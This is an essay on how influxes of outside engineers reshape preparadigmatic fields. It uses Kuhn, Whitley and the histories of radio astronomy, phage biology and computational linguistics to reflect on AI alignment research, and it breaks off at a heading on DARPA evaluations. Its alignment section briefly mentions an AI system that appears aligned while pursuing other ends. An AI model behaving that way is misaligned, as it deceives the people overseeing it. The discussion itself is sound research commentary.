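# How a sudden influx of outside engineers reshapes a preparadigmatic research field

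## What is a preparadigmatic field, and what could an influx of engineers change in it?

A research field is preparadigmatic when its researchers do not yet share problems, methods and standards for judging results. The term goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who wrote about the "pre-paradigm" schools in optics before Newton and in electrical research before Benjamin Franklin. Occasionally, such a field gains many newcomers relative to its size within a few years. Radio astronomy, molecular biology and computational linguistics drew people from other fields during the twentieth century. Engineers have been joining AI alignment research since about 2020, many of them generalists who are skilled at building and testing systems but have no training in the field.

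An influx of outside engineers may speed up a field, narrow it, or do both at once. It could narrow the field by drawing effort away from foundational problems, which concern the field's basic concepts and for which nobody can yet say what progress would look like, toward tractable problems on which a competent newcomer can show progress within months.

### Science before a paradigm

In *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn used "paradigm" for a concrete scientific achievement that draws a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches and leaves them plenty of problems to solve. His best example of a field without a paradigm is the study of electricity in the early eighteenth century, when there were almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters. One group took attraction and the generation of charge by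 friction as the basic facts. They explained repulsion as a sort of mechanical rebound and put off studying conduction, which Stephen Gray had only just discovered. Another group thought attraction and repulsion were equally basic, but could explain only the simplest cases of conduction. A third group thought of electricity as a fluid that ran through conductors, but had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion. Most of these experimenters read each other's work, but they still did not agree.

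Kuhn thought the trouble began with how facts were gathered, because people without a theory have no reason to prefer one fact to another and so collect whatever is "ready to hand". The early natural histories of electricity are long and detailed, but almost none mention that chaff bounces off a rubbed glass rod after being drawn to it. Their writers thought the bounce was a mechanical effect and left it out.

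The deadlock ended because one school worked intensively on its own partial view. If electricity was a fluid, it ought to be possible to bottle it, and several members of the fluid school tried. Their attempts produced the Leyden jar, a device that stores charge, which at least two investigators developed independently in the early 1740s. Franklin's explanation of how the jar worked became the most persuasive argument for his theory. The theory still could not account for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies. In Kuhn's view it did not have to, because a new paradigm needs only to do better than its rivals on a few problems that the field already regards as acute.

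After that the electricians stopped arguing about fundamentals. They built special equipment, studied selected phenomena in far more detail, and began to write short articles for one another instead of books for anyone interested. The profession ignored those who held on to the older views. A paradigm also influences which problems its community takes up. In a later chapter, *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, Kuhn argued that scientists with a paradigm choose problems they can assume have solutions, and reject others as metaphysics, as another discipline's concern, or as too much trouble. This can cut them off from socially important problems that their tools do not fit. He doubted that finding a cure for cancer or a lasting peace was a puzzle in his sense, because either might have no solution.

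In Kuhn's account, sciences narrow as they mature, so a field that narrows has not necessarily gone wrong. The electricians as a group narrowed their work after an achievement had persuaded them. But a field could also narrow without such an achievement, because many people arrive who share a set of tools. The two kinds of narrowing would look much alike from outside, at least for a few years.

### Why a loosely organised field is easy to enter and to redirect

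Kuhn's account explains little about why some fields admit outsiders and others do not. In the 1980s, the sociologist Richard Whitley compared fields on two measures, task uncertainty and mutual dependence. *Characterising Information Systems in Australia* (Ridley, 2006) quotes his definitions. Task uncertainty decreases with "the extent to which work techniques are well understood and produce reliable results". Mutual dependence is the degree to which researchers need particular groups of colleagues in order to contribute competently to shared goals. According to *Is there a Reputational Hierarchy in Management?* (2007), a blog post on Whitley's ideas, physics and economics both have model problems with model solutions and a fair amount of agreement about who ranks high, while management has neither.

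Whitley calls a field with high task uncertainty and low mutual dependence a "fragmented adhocracy". Its members make scattered contributions to shifting goals, and local pressures shape much of their work. Such a field is open to the general public because it tends to lack a technical language that excludes outsiders.

The same two measures that explain how newcomers can enter a field also explain how they can redirect it. When mutual dependence is low, newcomers can make careers without winning over the incumbents (the people already in the field), as long as an employer, a funder or their old discipline values the work. And when task uncertainty is high, incumbents who think the new work is poor have no agreed test to show that it is.

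Information systems, the study of how organisations use computers, has been a standard example of a fragmented adhocracy for decades. Hirschheim and Klein (2003), in *Crisis in the IS Field?*, feared that it would split into specialties which other business disciplines could absorb. Ridley reports that they also held that academics from other disciplines controlled the field's rewards and punishments, and so drove its research to become more theoretical and less applied. Outsiders redirect a field toward what they value, which in this case was theory, so an influx of engineers might be expected to make a field more applied.

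A field's openness to outsiders can end. Until the late 1950s, American business schools drew on economics, mathematics and psychology to teach management. Once enough people had earned doctorates in management itself, departments could require one for an appointment, and researchers depended less on the approval of outside audiences.

Whitley also distinguished doubt about whether techniques work from doubt about which problems matter. Engineers who build reliable tools reduce the first kind of doubt but may not reduce the second.

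### AI alignment and the quarrel over the label

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the concern to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people should be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they want. Several problems remain open. Designers can reward the wrong behaviour in training. A system can learn a goal that fits its training and then pursue something unwanted in new conditions, or it can appear aligned while pursuing other ends. Empirical alignment research consists of experiments on existing AI models, while conceptual alignment research proceeds by argument, definition or proof.

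Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, has called alignment "largely preparadigmatic" and thinks there is a high chance it will need a paradigm shift before anyone makes substantial progress on aligning superhuman systems. The usual reason for the label is that researchers have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods, as Dovetail, a group that works on the theory of agents, explains in *Pre-paradigmatic*. CIFAR's *Fonds d'alignement demande de propositions* (2025), a Canadian call for alignment proposals, reflects this lack of agreement. It covers cryptography, complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and benchmark design, among other things. But Dovetail adds that people do broadly agree on the cluster of phenomena and problems that need a paradigm.

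Others reject the label for mechanistic interpretability, the subfield that tries to work out what computations go on inside a neural network. Lee Sharkey argued in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) that it already has a paradigm, has been through two waves of work within it, and has lately entered a crisis. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* argues the opposite, drawing on Kuhn's description of mostly random fact-gathering. Some of the disagreement may be about what the word means. A participant in *Conversation about paradigms*, an online discussion, remarked that most people who call alignment pre-paradigmatic do not seem to have read Kuhn.

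A more serious objection is that Kuhn is the wrong guide, and that people should study large engineering projects such as the Apollo programme instead. Kuhn's scheme rests on his own case studies, and the critics know of no work that has tested it on data from recent decades. He wrote mostly about sciences that aim at discovery, in which people without a shared framework can disagree about what counts as an explanation. Alignment aims to build something, an advanced AI system that is good for people, and the critics think its researchers agree on that goal and are confused only about how to reach it. They also expect a theory of AI agents to look more like biology than like physics, with much of the work still to do once the broad picture is clear. An agreed goal of building something and a large amount of such later work would both favour engineers.

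Kuhn linked the founding of journals and professional societies to a field's first paradigm, but exempted medicine, technology and law, which exist to meet a need outside the field.

Still, the objection assumes that alignment researchers agree on their goals, and the evidence for that is mixed. In the Apollo program, everyone could tell whether a crew had landed on the Moon and come home, and the engineers could plan the flight with Newton's mechanics. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* points out that alignment, by contrast, can have different targets, and denies that anyone can reliably guarantee it across open-ended conditions of use. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a related confusion in the wider field. Many AI safety researchers would probably accept that any project aimed at reducing harm from AI belongs to their subject, yet research on some of these harms is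 often treated as marginal or as not safety research at all.

The Apollo comparison therefore fits the parts of alignment where people agree on what a good result is, such as a monitor that must catch one specified kind of misbehaviour, but it fits the rest badly. High task uncertainty and low mutual dependence among researchers would be enough to make the field easy for an influx to redirect, whether or not it has a paradigm.

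### Methods, problems and standards of evidence

Newcomers can change how a field works, what it works on and what it accepts as a result.

Engineers bring instruments, code and a habit of testing things. Kuhn thought technology was vital to the birth of many sciences, because crafts such as metallurgy supplied facts that casual observation would have missed. But his account of early electrical research suggests that better measurement may not be enough. Experimenters before Coulomb measured electrical forces with ordinary pan balances and found no simple or consistent regularity, and their readings remained, in Kuhn's phrase, "mere facts". They chiefly lacked a theory to guide their measurements, rather than skill with apparatus. Coulomb succeeded because he already thought that every particle of electric fluid acts on every other at a distance, and he designed an apparatus to measure the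 force between point charges.

Streetlighting in research means working on a problem because it is easy to work on, whether or not it matters most. The term comes from an old joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight, although he dropped them somewhere else, because the light is better there. The early collectors of electrical facts whom Kuhn describes did something close to this, and Ridley suspects that ease of gathering data has guided some research in information systems. Some alignment researchers accuse their own field of streetlighting. To support that accusation, they have to show that people chose problems because they were easy, since an easy problem may also be an important one. Engineers can change which problems are easy, because a new instrument sometimes makes it possible to work on a problem that was previously intractable.

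Standards of evidence probably matter most in the long run, because they determine which later work counts. *Zoom In* (2020), a paper by interpretability researchers, reports that their field had no shared sense of how to evaluate work, and that people proposed borrowing standards from neighbouring fields. Researchers with a background in deep learning, the training of large neural networks, tended to want a benchmark, a lasting public test that scores every method in the same way. Those from human-computer interaction might prefer to try the methods out on users. These preferences came from the researchers' backgrounds rather than from findings about interpretability, so a large enough influx from one background could set the standard by outnumbering everyone else. If that influx came from deep learning, problems that nobody can build a benchmark for would become harder to publish on, however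 important they were.

### Two senses of narrowing, and what "faster" means

People who say that growth narrows a field may mean that a smaller share of its effort goes to foundational problems, or that fewer people work on them. Suppose 300 engineers join a field of 100 researchers, 40 of whom work on foundational problems. If 20 of the engineers take up foundational work, the number of people doing it rises from 40 to 60, but their share of the field falls from 40% to 15%. If none of the engineers do, and 15 of the original researchers leave foundational work to supervise them, the number falls to 25 and the share to about 6%. The shares alone would suggest heavy narrowing in both cases, although the number of people doing foundational work falls only in the second.

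Gao has sketched how an influx could either increase or reduce the effort spent on directions that could produce a paradigm. Incremental work might attract attention and money to the field, and so raise the absolute number of people working on those directions. Alternatively, cautious funders might insist on visible output, and researchers would have to divert part of their time to work that such funders can follow. Gao had no data for either possibility and suggested that a historical study could sort them out. A head count would miss the diverted time, which is a reason to measure effort in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full working time.

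A field's speed of progress is harder to measure than its narrowing. Papers and citations are easy to count, but an influx can change what people publish and whom they cite as well as how much they discover. When electricians moved from books to short articles, their publication count would have risen even if they had learned nothing new. Counting discoveries can instead understate progress. Kuhn noted that electricians added few new sorts of phenomena in the half-century after 1740, when their subject became a mature science, so a tally of new effects would have shown it slowing down. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability articles, includes a similar warning that, unlike researchers in a mature field, those in a young one have not yet learned which summary statistics to trust and where they mislead.

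One remedy is to wait. A contributor to *Conversation about paradigms* suggested taking results from some years ago that researchers now regard as progress, and checking how highly researchers rated them at the time. The check is worth making, but it relies on the judgment of those still in the field. If engineers have taken over, people trained by engineers will decide what counted as progress, and those who might have disagreed will have left or lost their audience.

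A better measure of speed would use problems chosen in advance. Before the newcomers arrive, or as early as possible, rival groups of incumbents would name problems that they all consider important. Observers would later record when somebody solved one to the satisfaction of groups that did not share the solver's approach. Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar nearly passes this test. Few fields have kept such records, so most of the evidence on speed has to come from the flawed counts, considered together with what people at the time thought they were trying to do.

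The historical cases also differ in who came, how many came and why. Physicists and engineers helped to found radio astronomy and molecular biology, where they had few established researchers to displace. Speech engineers entered computational linguistics when it already had established researchers with their own methods. Newcomers did not enter fields at random, and talented people may well have chosen fields that were about to advance quickly anyway. The cases can therefore show how an influx affected a field under particular conditions, but not how likely an influx is to affect alignment in the same way.

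## How did engineers and physicists help to found radio astronomy and molecular biology?

### From Jansky's hiss to the radar groups

In 1931 Karl Jansky, who was tracking down sources of interference for Bell Telephone Laboratories in New Jersey, picked up a faint hiss on a large rotating antenna. By 1933 he had traced it to the Milky Way. Jansky had trained as a physicist, though popular accounts call him a radio engineer. According to *Serendipitous Discoveries in Radio Astronomy* (Kellermann and Sheets), he wrote to his parents that engineering terms such as "attenuators" were almost foreign to him. The discovery made the front page of the *New York Times*, and two researchers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) reproduced it in 1935. The work then stalled because Bell Labs was short of money in the Depression and had other jobs for Jansky, and the astronomers who took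 an interest did not know what to do next.

Grote Reber, a radio engineer, read Jansky's papers and in 1937 built a 31-foot dish in his backyard in Wheaton, Illinois, with his own money. He looked first at high frequencies, where the theories of the time predicted the strongest signal, and found nothing. In late 1938 he tried a much lower frequency and detected the Milky Way. Sullivan (2009), in *Cosmic Noise*, a history of early radio astronomy, concludes that Reber's pioneering work had little influence in the decade after World War II. Cohen (2010), reviewing the book, says the same of Jansky's.

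Radio astronomy grew out of wartime radar. In 1942 British coastal radars picked up strong interference, which Stanley Hey, a scientist working for the Army, traced to the Sun. By the end of 1945 there were four main groups studying radio noise from space. Hey led one, which went back to military work in 1948. Martin Ryle led one at Cambridge, Bernard Lovell led one at Manchester, with a field station at Jodrell Bank, and Joseph Pawsey led one at the Radiophysics Laboratory in Sydney. Ryle, Lovell and Pawsey had all done radar research during the war. Many of the people around them had too, and knew little astronomy at first, as Robertson (2014) notes in a review of *A Single Sky*, a history of the field.

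In *Astronomy Transformed* (1976), David Edge, a former Cambridge radio astronomer, and the sociologist Michael Mulkay used the British groups to study how new areas of science emerge and when scientists get into disputes. *Signal and noise*, a later discussion of the same history by Hooker, Goss and Ekers, sorts the founding teams by where they worked. Some teams, such as those at Cambridge and Manchester, were physicists who returned to university physics departments after the war. The Sydney team stayed together in its government laboratory. Elsewhere, astronomers took the initiative, or the team belonged to an electrical engineering department.

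The last arrangement was common in the United States, which had a huge radar programme and plenty of military money but lagged behind Britain and Australia in radio astronomy. Sullivan thinks that physicists found it easier than electrical engineers to move from radio to astronomy. The United States also lagged because its military wanted work at higher frequencies, where the equipment of the time could do little radio astronomy, and because its optical astronomy was so strong that it discouraged a rival. The comparison cannot separate these causes, but it shows that engineers and money were not enough.

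### What radar skills made possible

The hard part of observing at radio wavelengths was telling where a signal came from. The smallest angle an antenna can resolve is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width, so at a wavelength of 3.7 metres an antenna would have to be about 200 metres wide to separate two sources one degree apart. Radio astronomers avoided the need for such a wide antenna by using interferometers, which combine the signals from two small antennas placed far apart. As a source crosses the sky, its waves reach the two antennas in step, then out of step, then in step again, and the timing of this pattern gives the source's position. Placing the antennas farther apart makes the pattern finer.

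Optical physicists had used the same principle for decades, but in the National Radio Astronomy Observatory's *Interview with Martin Ryle on 19 August 1976*, Ryle recalled that he had forgotten his physics by the end of the war and reached the idea by thinking about aerials. The Sydney group needed only one antenna, on a sea cliff, because the reflection from the water served as the second. In 1945 and 1946 they used this setup to trace bursts of solar radio noise to sunspot regions.

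In these years the groups mostly pointed the equipment they had at whatever it could detect. Sullivan describes a gradual shift from "blind" empiricism with available tools to research programmes built around astronomical questions. The early work was close to streetlighting, or choosing what to study because it is easy to study. It was very successful, probably because almost nobody had looked at the sky at these wavelengths before, so a newcomer with a good receiver was likely to find something. That would not be true in a field where many people have already tried the easy observations.

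Radio methods also answered questions that astronomers had already posed. One was whether some meteors come from interstellar space. Between 1948 and 1952, groups at Jodrell Bank and in Canada measured meteor speeds by radar and found none that implied an origin outside the solar system. Another was whether hydrogen atoms in space emit at a wavelength of 21 centimetres, as the Dutch astronomer Hendrik van de Hulst had predicted in 1944. His colleague Jan Oort spent years trying to get a receiver built. Oort's first engineer made little progress, but his second, Lex Muller, detected the hydrogen line in 1951, shortly after Harold Ewen and Edward Purcell at Harvard. Sullivan counts it among the few discoveries in early radio astronomy that were not accidents.

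### How the newcomers learned astronomy

Bernard Mills came closer than most of the founders to being a generalist engineer. Frater, Goss and Wendt (2013), in *Bernard Yarnton Mills 1920-2011*, describe how he took an engineering degree in Sydney and worked on wartime radar displays, then on a million-volt X-ray tube and a digital computer. He joined Pawsey's radio astronomy group in 1948 and began with what he called "some necessary study of astronomy". Pawsey let him choose between looking for the hydrogen line and studying the small, intense radio sources then called "radio stars". Mills chose the second because the mystery intrigued him, and later wrote that a trained astronomer would no doubt have chosen the first.

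His ignorance may have helped, since the sources turned out to be very important, but it also left him dependent on others. In 1949 he and a colleague, Aidan Thomas, measured the position of the source Cygnus A and found a small, faint nebula there on a photograph. Mills took it for an object in our own galaxy. He wrote to Rudolph Minkowski, a leading optical astronomer in California, who told him that the position was too uncertain to identify any one object. The uncertainty was 1.1 minutes of arc in one direction and 3 in the other. In 1951 Graham Smith at Cambridge reduced this to 0.2 and 1. Using Smith's position, Walter Baade and Minkowski confirmed in 1954 that the source was the nebula Mills and Thomas had found, and that it was a distant galaxy.

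Minkowski had rejected a correct answer, but for a good reason. Mills remembered the episode as the start of a healthy scepticism toward authority. The episode also shows that the incumbents applied a standard the newcomers lacked. Any patch of sky that a radio telescope could pick out contained many stars and galaxies, and only someone who could recognise an unusual one could say which was the likely source. Baade and Minkowski worked with all the radio groups, and according to Sullivan, an optical match gave a radio source a reality it otherwise lacked.

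Sullivan found that most other astronomers were neutral towards the radio workers, while some supported them and others patronised or dismissed them. The reception was warmer in England than in the United States, and in Australia optical astronomy was too weak to matter much. Radio astronomers gradually moved from the International Union of Radio Science to the International Astronomical Union, and their subject became a specialty within astronomy instead of a separate discipline.

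In 1953 and 1954 Mills spent six months in the United States, where he took a postgraduate course on stellar structure and talked with leading astrophysicists. He called his months at Caltech a turning point in his understanding of the subject. His biographers say he completed the change from engineer to astronomer in 1958, ten years after he joined Pawsey.

### The dispute over the 2C survey

By 1953 radio astronomers had catalogued more than 200 sources, but only 10 to 15 had good optical identifications. Sullivan reports that the surveys "profoundly disagree". A team at Jodrell Bank compared its source list with two others and found no agreement where the lists covered the same sky. The groups used different instruments and had no common rule for deciding when a bump on a paper chart was a real source.

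This became a public quarrel when Ryle used a survey to test a theory of the universe. Apparent brightness falls with the square of distance, so a telescope that can detect sources four times fainter can see twice as far and covers eight times the volume. If sources of equal power fill space evenly, the number of sources *N* brighter than a given level *S* therefore grows as *S* to the power −1.5, and a graph of log *N* against log *S* has a slope of −1.5. The steady-state theory, which held that the universe looks much the same at all times, required a flatter slope. A slope steeper than −1.5 would mean an excess of faint sources. Because radio waves from distant sources left them long ago, the excess would suggest that sources were once more common and that the universe had changed.

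The Second Cambridge survey (2C) appeared in 1955 and listed 1,936 sources. The slope of its source counts was about −3. A tenfold drop in brightness increases the number of sources about 32 times at a slope of −1.5 and a thousand times at −3. Ryle announced in a lecture at Oxford that the steady-state theory was effectively ruled out. Until recently, he had argued that the sources were nearby stars, disagreeing with Thomas Gold and Fred Hoyle, two of the theory's founders, who thought the sources could be far outside our galaxy.

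In Sydney, Mills had meanwhile built a cross-shaped telescope, with arms 450 metres long, that could pick out a single narrow patch of sky. He and Bruce Slee surveyed a region that 2C had also covered. In *A Preliminary Survey of Radio Sources in a Limited Region*, Mills and Slee (1957) listed 383 sources there and found their catalogue "almost completely discordant" with the Cambridge one. They saw no clear cosmological effect in their own counts and wrote that conclusions about the universe drawn from 2C were without foundation.

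Most of the sources that the Cambridge team counted in its 2C survey were artefacts. *Resolving the Radio Source Background* (2012) describes the great majority of 2C's entries as "confusion bumps". Confusion occurs when a telescope with poor resolution blends several weak sources that lie close together into one apparent source, which looks stronger than any of them. *Extragalactic Radio Continuum Surveys and the Transformation of Radio Astronomy* (2017) instead attributes the artefacts to strong sources that the instrument picked up from outside its main field of view.

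In *The Problem of Confusion in Surveys of Sources*, Ryle objected that confusion affects every survey limited by resolution, and that people wrongly thought interferometers suffered more than telescopes with a single narrow beam. He was partly right, since some of the large sources in the later Sydney catalogue also turned out to be blends. In the discussion of *Preliminary statistics of discrete sources obtained with the Mills Cross*, an early report on the Sydney counts, Gold observed that both surveys' slopes steepened near the limit of the instrument, where one would expect errors to accumulate.

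Ryle's collaborator Peter Scheuer found a way to deal with the blending of sources without counting them individually. He calculated how often the pen on the chart recorder should swing by each amount if sources of various brightnesses overlapped at random, and compared the result with the actual 2C record. His method, which became known as P(D) for the probability of a deflection *D*, used the blending as data. It showed that the 2C recordings were consistent with the Sydney results, and that there was a real excess of faint sources, though a much smaller one than Ryle had claimed.

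Cambridge's next survey, 3C, confirmed that 2C was badly confused and that Mills had been right about the data. Frater and colleagues write that Ryle knew from preliminary results by late 1957 that the 2C slope was unreliable, but would not withdraw his claims. *Radio and Millimeter Continuum Surveys and their Astrophysical Implications* (2009) reports that the Sydney team arrived at a slope of −1.65 after corrections. By 1968 Ryle put it at −1.8, which, according to *Star formation across cosmic time with radio surveys* (2018), bore out his original interpretation. By then the larger argument was mostly over, because in 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson of Bell Labs had accidentally discovered radiation left over from the early universe.

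Ryle's group made the mistake despite being among the best in the world at building instruments. They had moved into cosmology before anyone had worked out how many faint sources a given telescope could reliably tell apart. Secrecy made the problem worse. Ryle was reluctant to visit other groups or let them visit his, and Mills had to reconstruct one Cambridge technique from a rumour. In *Radio sources and the log N–log S controversy* (1984), Mills traced the dispute as much to differing philosophies of research as to the observations. The field recovered within a few years because a second group had a different kind of telescope, could observe some of the same sky, and did not need Ryle's approval to publish.

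### Delbrück and the phage treaty

In molecular biology, the newcomers had to choose a standard object to study. Max Delbrück, a German theoretical physicist, wanted to know what a gene was. He planned to work on fruit flies during a visit to Caltech in the late 1930s, but a chance conversation led him to bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect bacteria. According to *Deep Reads*, a survey of histories of molecular genetics, physicists interested in biology had not taken up phages before then, although biologists had known of them for about twenty years. The geneticist Hermann Muller had already suggested them as the simplest model of a gene.

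Phages multiply in well under an hour and are easy to count. A researcher spreads a diluted sample over a plate of bacteria, each phage kills the bacteria around it, and the number of clear spots, or plaques, gives the number of phages. *Bacteriophage titering by optical density means* quotes the molecular biologist Gunther Stent, who thought in 1963 that this assay had probably done more than any other single factor to make the growth of phage research possible. Delbrück learned his phage methods from Emory Ellis, a biochemist who was already using them at Caltech.

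At the end of 1940 Delbrück met Salvador Luria, an Italian refugee who had trained as a doctor. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993), Luria later remarked that probably nobody else was then studying phage with the questions of molecular biology in mind. In 1943 they published an experiment on an old question in bacteriology. When a phage attacks a culture of bacteria, a few survive and pass on their resistance. The question was whether contact with the phage causes the resistance or whether random mutations had already made a few bacteria resistant.

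Luria and Delbrück grew many small cultures separately, then exposed each to phage. If contact with phage caused resistance, every bacterium would have the same small chance of surviving, and the number of survivors would vary only modestly between cultures. If resistance instead came from random mutations while the cultures grew, a culture with an early mutation would contain many resistant descendants, and most others would contain few or none. They found the second pattern. The equipment was simple, and the experiment's strength lay in the statistics, which Delbrück worked out. His analysis is probably the best evidence that a physicist's training gave the new field something biologists had not.

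Comparing results between laboratories was harder. Until 1944 most phage workers used viruses and bacteria they had isolated themselves, so when two workers' results disagreed, the cause might be an error or a different virus. According to a memoir of Delbrück from the National Academies Press, this made it almost impossible to build up comparable knowledge. Delbrück negotiated an agreement, later known as the phage treaty, to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, that all infect one strain of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Common evaluations make results comparable in another way, by running every group's system on the same task.

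The treaty deliberately limited the material its members studied but left them free to choose their questions, so that each laboratory could check and extend the others' work. In 1952, for example, Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase used T2 to show that a phage's DNA carries its genetic information. Researchers then narrowed their material further than the treaty required. They largely neglected T1, which survives drying and had a history of destroying laboratory cultures, as *The TolC and Lipopolysaccharide-Specific Escherichia coli Bacteriophage TLS* explains. According to *Genomes of the T4-related bacteriophages as windows on microbial genome evolution*, most early work used T2, and attention moved to its close relative T4 after Seymour Benzer's studies in the mid-1950s and after two other researchers made a large collection of T4 mutants and shared it freely.

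Restricting research to seven phages had a drawback, because all seven kill the bacteria they infect. Some other phages can lie dormant inside a bacterium for generations, a condition called lysogeny, and nobody could find that by studying the T phages. Delbrück doubted for years that lysogeny was real. André Lwoff began studying it at the Pasteur Institute in Paris in about 1949 with a different bacterium, and his work there became one of the foundations for understanding how cells switch genes on and off. This restriction did limited damage because the treaty bound only those who had joined it and the two sides stayed in touch. According to the National Academies Press memoir, many American phage workers later spent time at the Pasteur.

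### The summer course and the growth of the phage group

In 1945 Delbrück began a summer course on phage at the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory on Long Island. Mark Adams took it in its second year, then taught it almost every summer and wrote a standard guide to phage methods. Physicists, chemists and biologists could learn the plaque assay there within weeks from people who used it every day, working with the viruses specified in the phage treaty. Blue Skies Bench Space, an online history, says that the course aimed to turn participants into converts, and that almost every line of teachers and students in American molecular biology leads back to Delbrück, Luria or Hershey.

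Mullins (1972), in *The development of a scientific specialty*, traced the phage group's growth from a handful of people with a common question to a network of correspondents, then to clusters of teachers and students, and finally to a recognised specialty. Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, which summarises this line of work, says that most such groups fail and that success depends on having a research programme. Delbrück's group had a programme and a shared stock of viruses before it had many members, so new people could join work that was already succeeding.

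But the claim about American molecular biology leaves out a lot. *Chromosome replication, cell growth, division and shape*, a memoir by a bacterial physiologist, credits the revolution to two groups that hardly exchanged information, Delbrück's and the biochemists around Arthur Kornberg, who worked out how enzymes copy DNA. Oswald Avery and two colleagues at the Rockefeller Institute, none of whom came from physics, had reported in 1944 that DNA could pass a heritable trait from one bacterium to another.

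The biochemist Erwin Chargaff called molecular biology the practice of biochemistry without a licence. He had reason to complain about credit, because he had found that the four bases of DNA occur in matching amounts, adenine with thymine and guanine with cytosine, and this was one of the clues that led James Watson and Francis Crick to the double helix in 1953. He also objected to people who entered his subject without learning its chemistry. In 1968 a British working group under John Kendrew, himself a molecular biologist, acknowledged that many biochemists resented the name "molecular biology" because it covered territory that they had been among the first to explore.

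Historians have also questioned the role of physics in founding molecular biology. Olby remarks in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology* (1990) that when British experts praised the field in 1968, they traced it to the concepts of physics, chemistry and mathematics and did not mention biology. Evelyn Fox Keller argues in *Physics and the Emergence of Molecular Biology* (1990) that physics gave the new biology authority and a way of talking more than it supplied results. Lily Kay, in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), attributes much of the field's rise to the Rockefeller Foundation, which had funded physical and chemical approaches to biology since the 1930s. On Kay's account, money as well as curiosity drew physicists to the field. Warren Weaver, one of the foundation's officers, popularised the name "molecular biology" in 1938.

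Delbrück had hoped that the study of genes would reveal a paradox, and perhaps new laws of physics, but it did not. Rohn (2006), in *Remembering Max*, observes that heredity proved to depend merely on the making and breaking of hydrogen bonds. The answer to Delbrück's foundational question lay in ordinary chemistry, which biochemists had been studying all along. He contributed a simple organism, quantitative experiments, agreed materials and a way of training people, and these were useful even though the idea that had brought him to biology was wrong.

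### How these cohorts differ from a wave of generalists

Both fields gained a new means of observation at about the time the outsiders arrived. Radio astronomy gained the interferometer, and molecular biology gained a virus that anyone could count. The groups using them were small. In the early years in Sydney, Pawsey oversaw about a dozen young physicists and engineers, who worked in twos and threes at field stations around the city. He could suggest a project to each of them and notice when one was going wrong. Delbrück could negotiate a treaty among virus researchers because he knew most of them. If several hundred engineers joined a field over a few years, they would need far more research leads (experienced people who can choose problems and supervise) than these small groups did.

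The founders also had years to learn their new fields. Mills took ten years to become an astronomer, on a salary that did not depend on quick results in astronomy, and Delbrück spent several years on phage before the work that made him famous. Engineers hired to produce something within months might never learn which of their questions matter to the field, as Mills eventually did. The proposal to recruit physicists into alignment would therefore resemble these cases only if the physicists had years to learn the subject.

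A further difference is who judged the work. Sullivan estimates that radio astronomy was still only 3–6% of astronomy in 1953. Minkowski could reject an identification because he belonged to a much larger profession with its own telescopes and journals. The biochemists likewise kept their departments and could go on studying enzymes whatever the phage group thought. The newcomers came to need the incumbents' knowledge, and the incumbents were still there to provide it. But if 300 engineers joined a field of 100 researchers, three-quarters of the people judging its results would be newcomers.

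## What happened to computational linguistics when speech engineers arrived?

Speech engineers joined computational linguistics, the study of how computers can process human language, in large numbers around 1989. Because the field was already established by then, it resembles alignment research more closely than any of the other historical cases do. The incumbents mostly learned from the newcomers, whereas the physicists and engineers who founded radio astronomy had to learn astronomy from astronomers.

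### A small field that judged work by demonstration

Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) about how the field had changed during their careers. The most senior remembered a community centred on a few American institutions, where "everybody knew each other". In 1980 only 715 people published in the venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main society. DARPA, the US defence research agency, provided funding without requiring deliverables, which one interviewee called "patient money". Researchers demonstrated their programs on small artificial examples, and a program was a success if it did something colleagues had never seen a machine do.

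Most of these programs used handwritten rules that drew on linguistics and logic. *The Interaction between Linguistics and Computational Linguistics* (Baldwin and Kordoni, 2011) says that the field's explicit ties to linguistics proper were never as productive as expected. One failure shows how little the demonstrations could reveal. *New Methods, Current Trends and Software Infrastructure for NLP* (Cunningham, Wilks and Gaizauskas) describes a computer grammar of English that Wilks and a colleague began in 1985. By 1987 it was perhaps the largest of its type anywhere, and on inspection it looked virtually complete. But when they tested it on sentences picked at random from a newspaper, it found a single complete analysis for almost none of them. They suspected that other large grammars of the time did no better, and noted that people seldom reported such results.

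In Whitley's terms, the field had high task uncertainty. Experts could approve a grammar that incorrectly analyzed nearly every sentence in a newspaper.

### Speech recognition as a statistical problem

Meanwhile, speech recognition engineers had found a way to do without most of the linguistics. Frederick Jelinek led the best-known group, at IBM, from 1972. He had previously led a group at Cornell that worked on information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over noisy channels, as he recalled in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009), his speech accepting a lifetime award from the ACL.

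The IBM approach treated speech as a message of this sort. Given a recorded sound *A*, the program looks for the sequence of words *W* that makes P(*W*) × P(*A* | *W*) as large as possible. P(*W*) is the probability that someone would say those words, which the engineers estimated by counting short runs of words in large collections of text. P(*A* | *W*) is the probability that those words would produce that sound, which they estimated from recordings. "Ice cream" and "I scream" can sound almost the same, but "ice cream" is far more common after "a bowl of", so the program can use the counts to choose it without any information about parts of speech.

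Jelinek is famous for joking that his speech recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist. By 1988 his group was publishing on translation, using the same reasoning. Their program treats a French sentence as an English one that has passed through a noisy channel, and looks for the English sentence most likely to have produced it.

For the second probability, speech engineers used hidden Markov models. These represent speech as a series of hidden states, roughly corresponding to parts of sounds, each of which can produce different measurable signals with different probabilities. Such models had existed since the 1960s, according to Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), a history of AI research based partly on 45 interviews. John Makhoul, who helped build them at the engineering company BBN, told Koch and Peterson that linguists had dismissed the approach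 as "dumb engineering". The linguists' view was partly reasonable, because for many years computers were too slow, and digital recordings too scarce, to estimate so many probabilities well.

### How DARPA's evaluations worked

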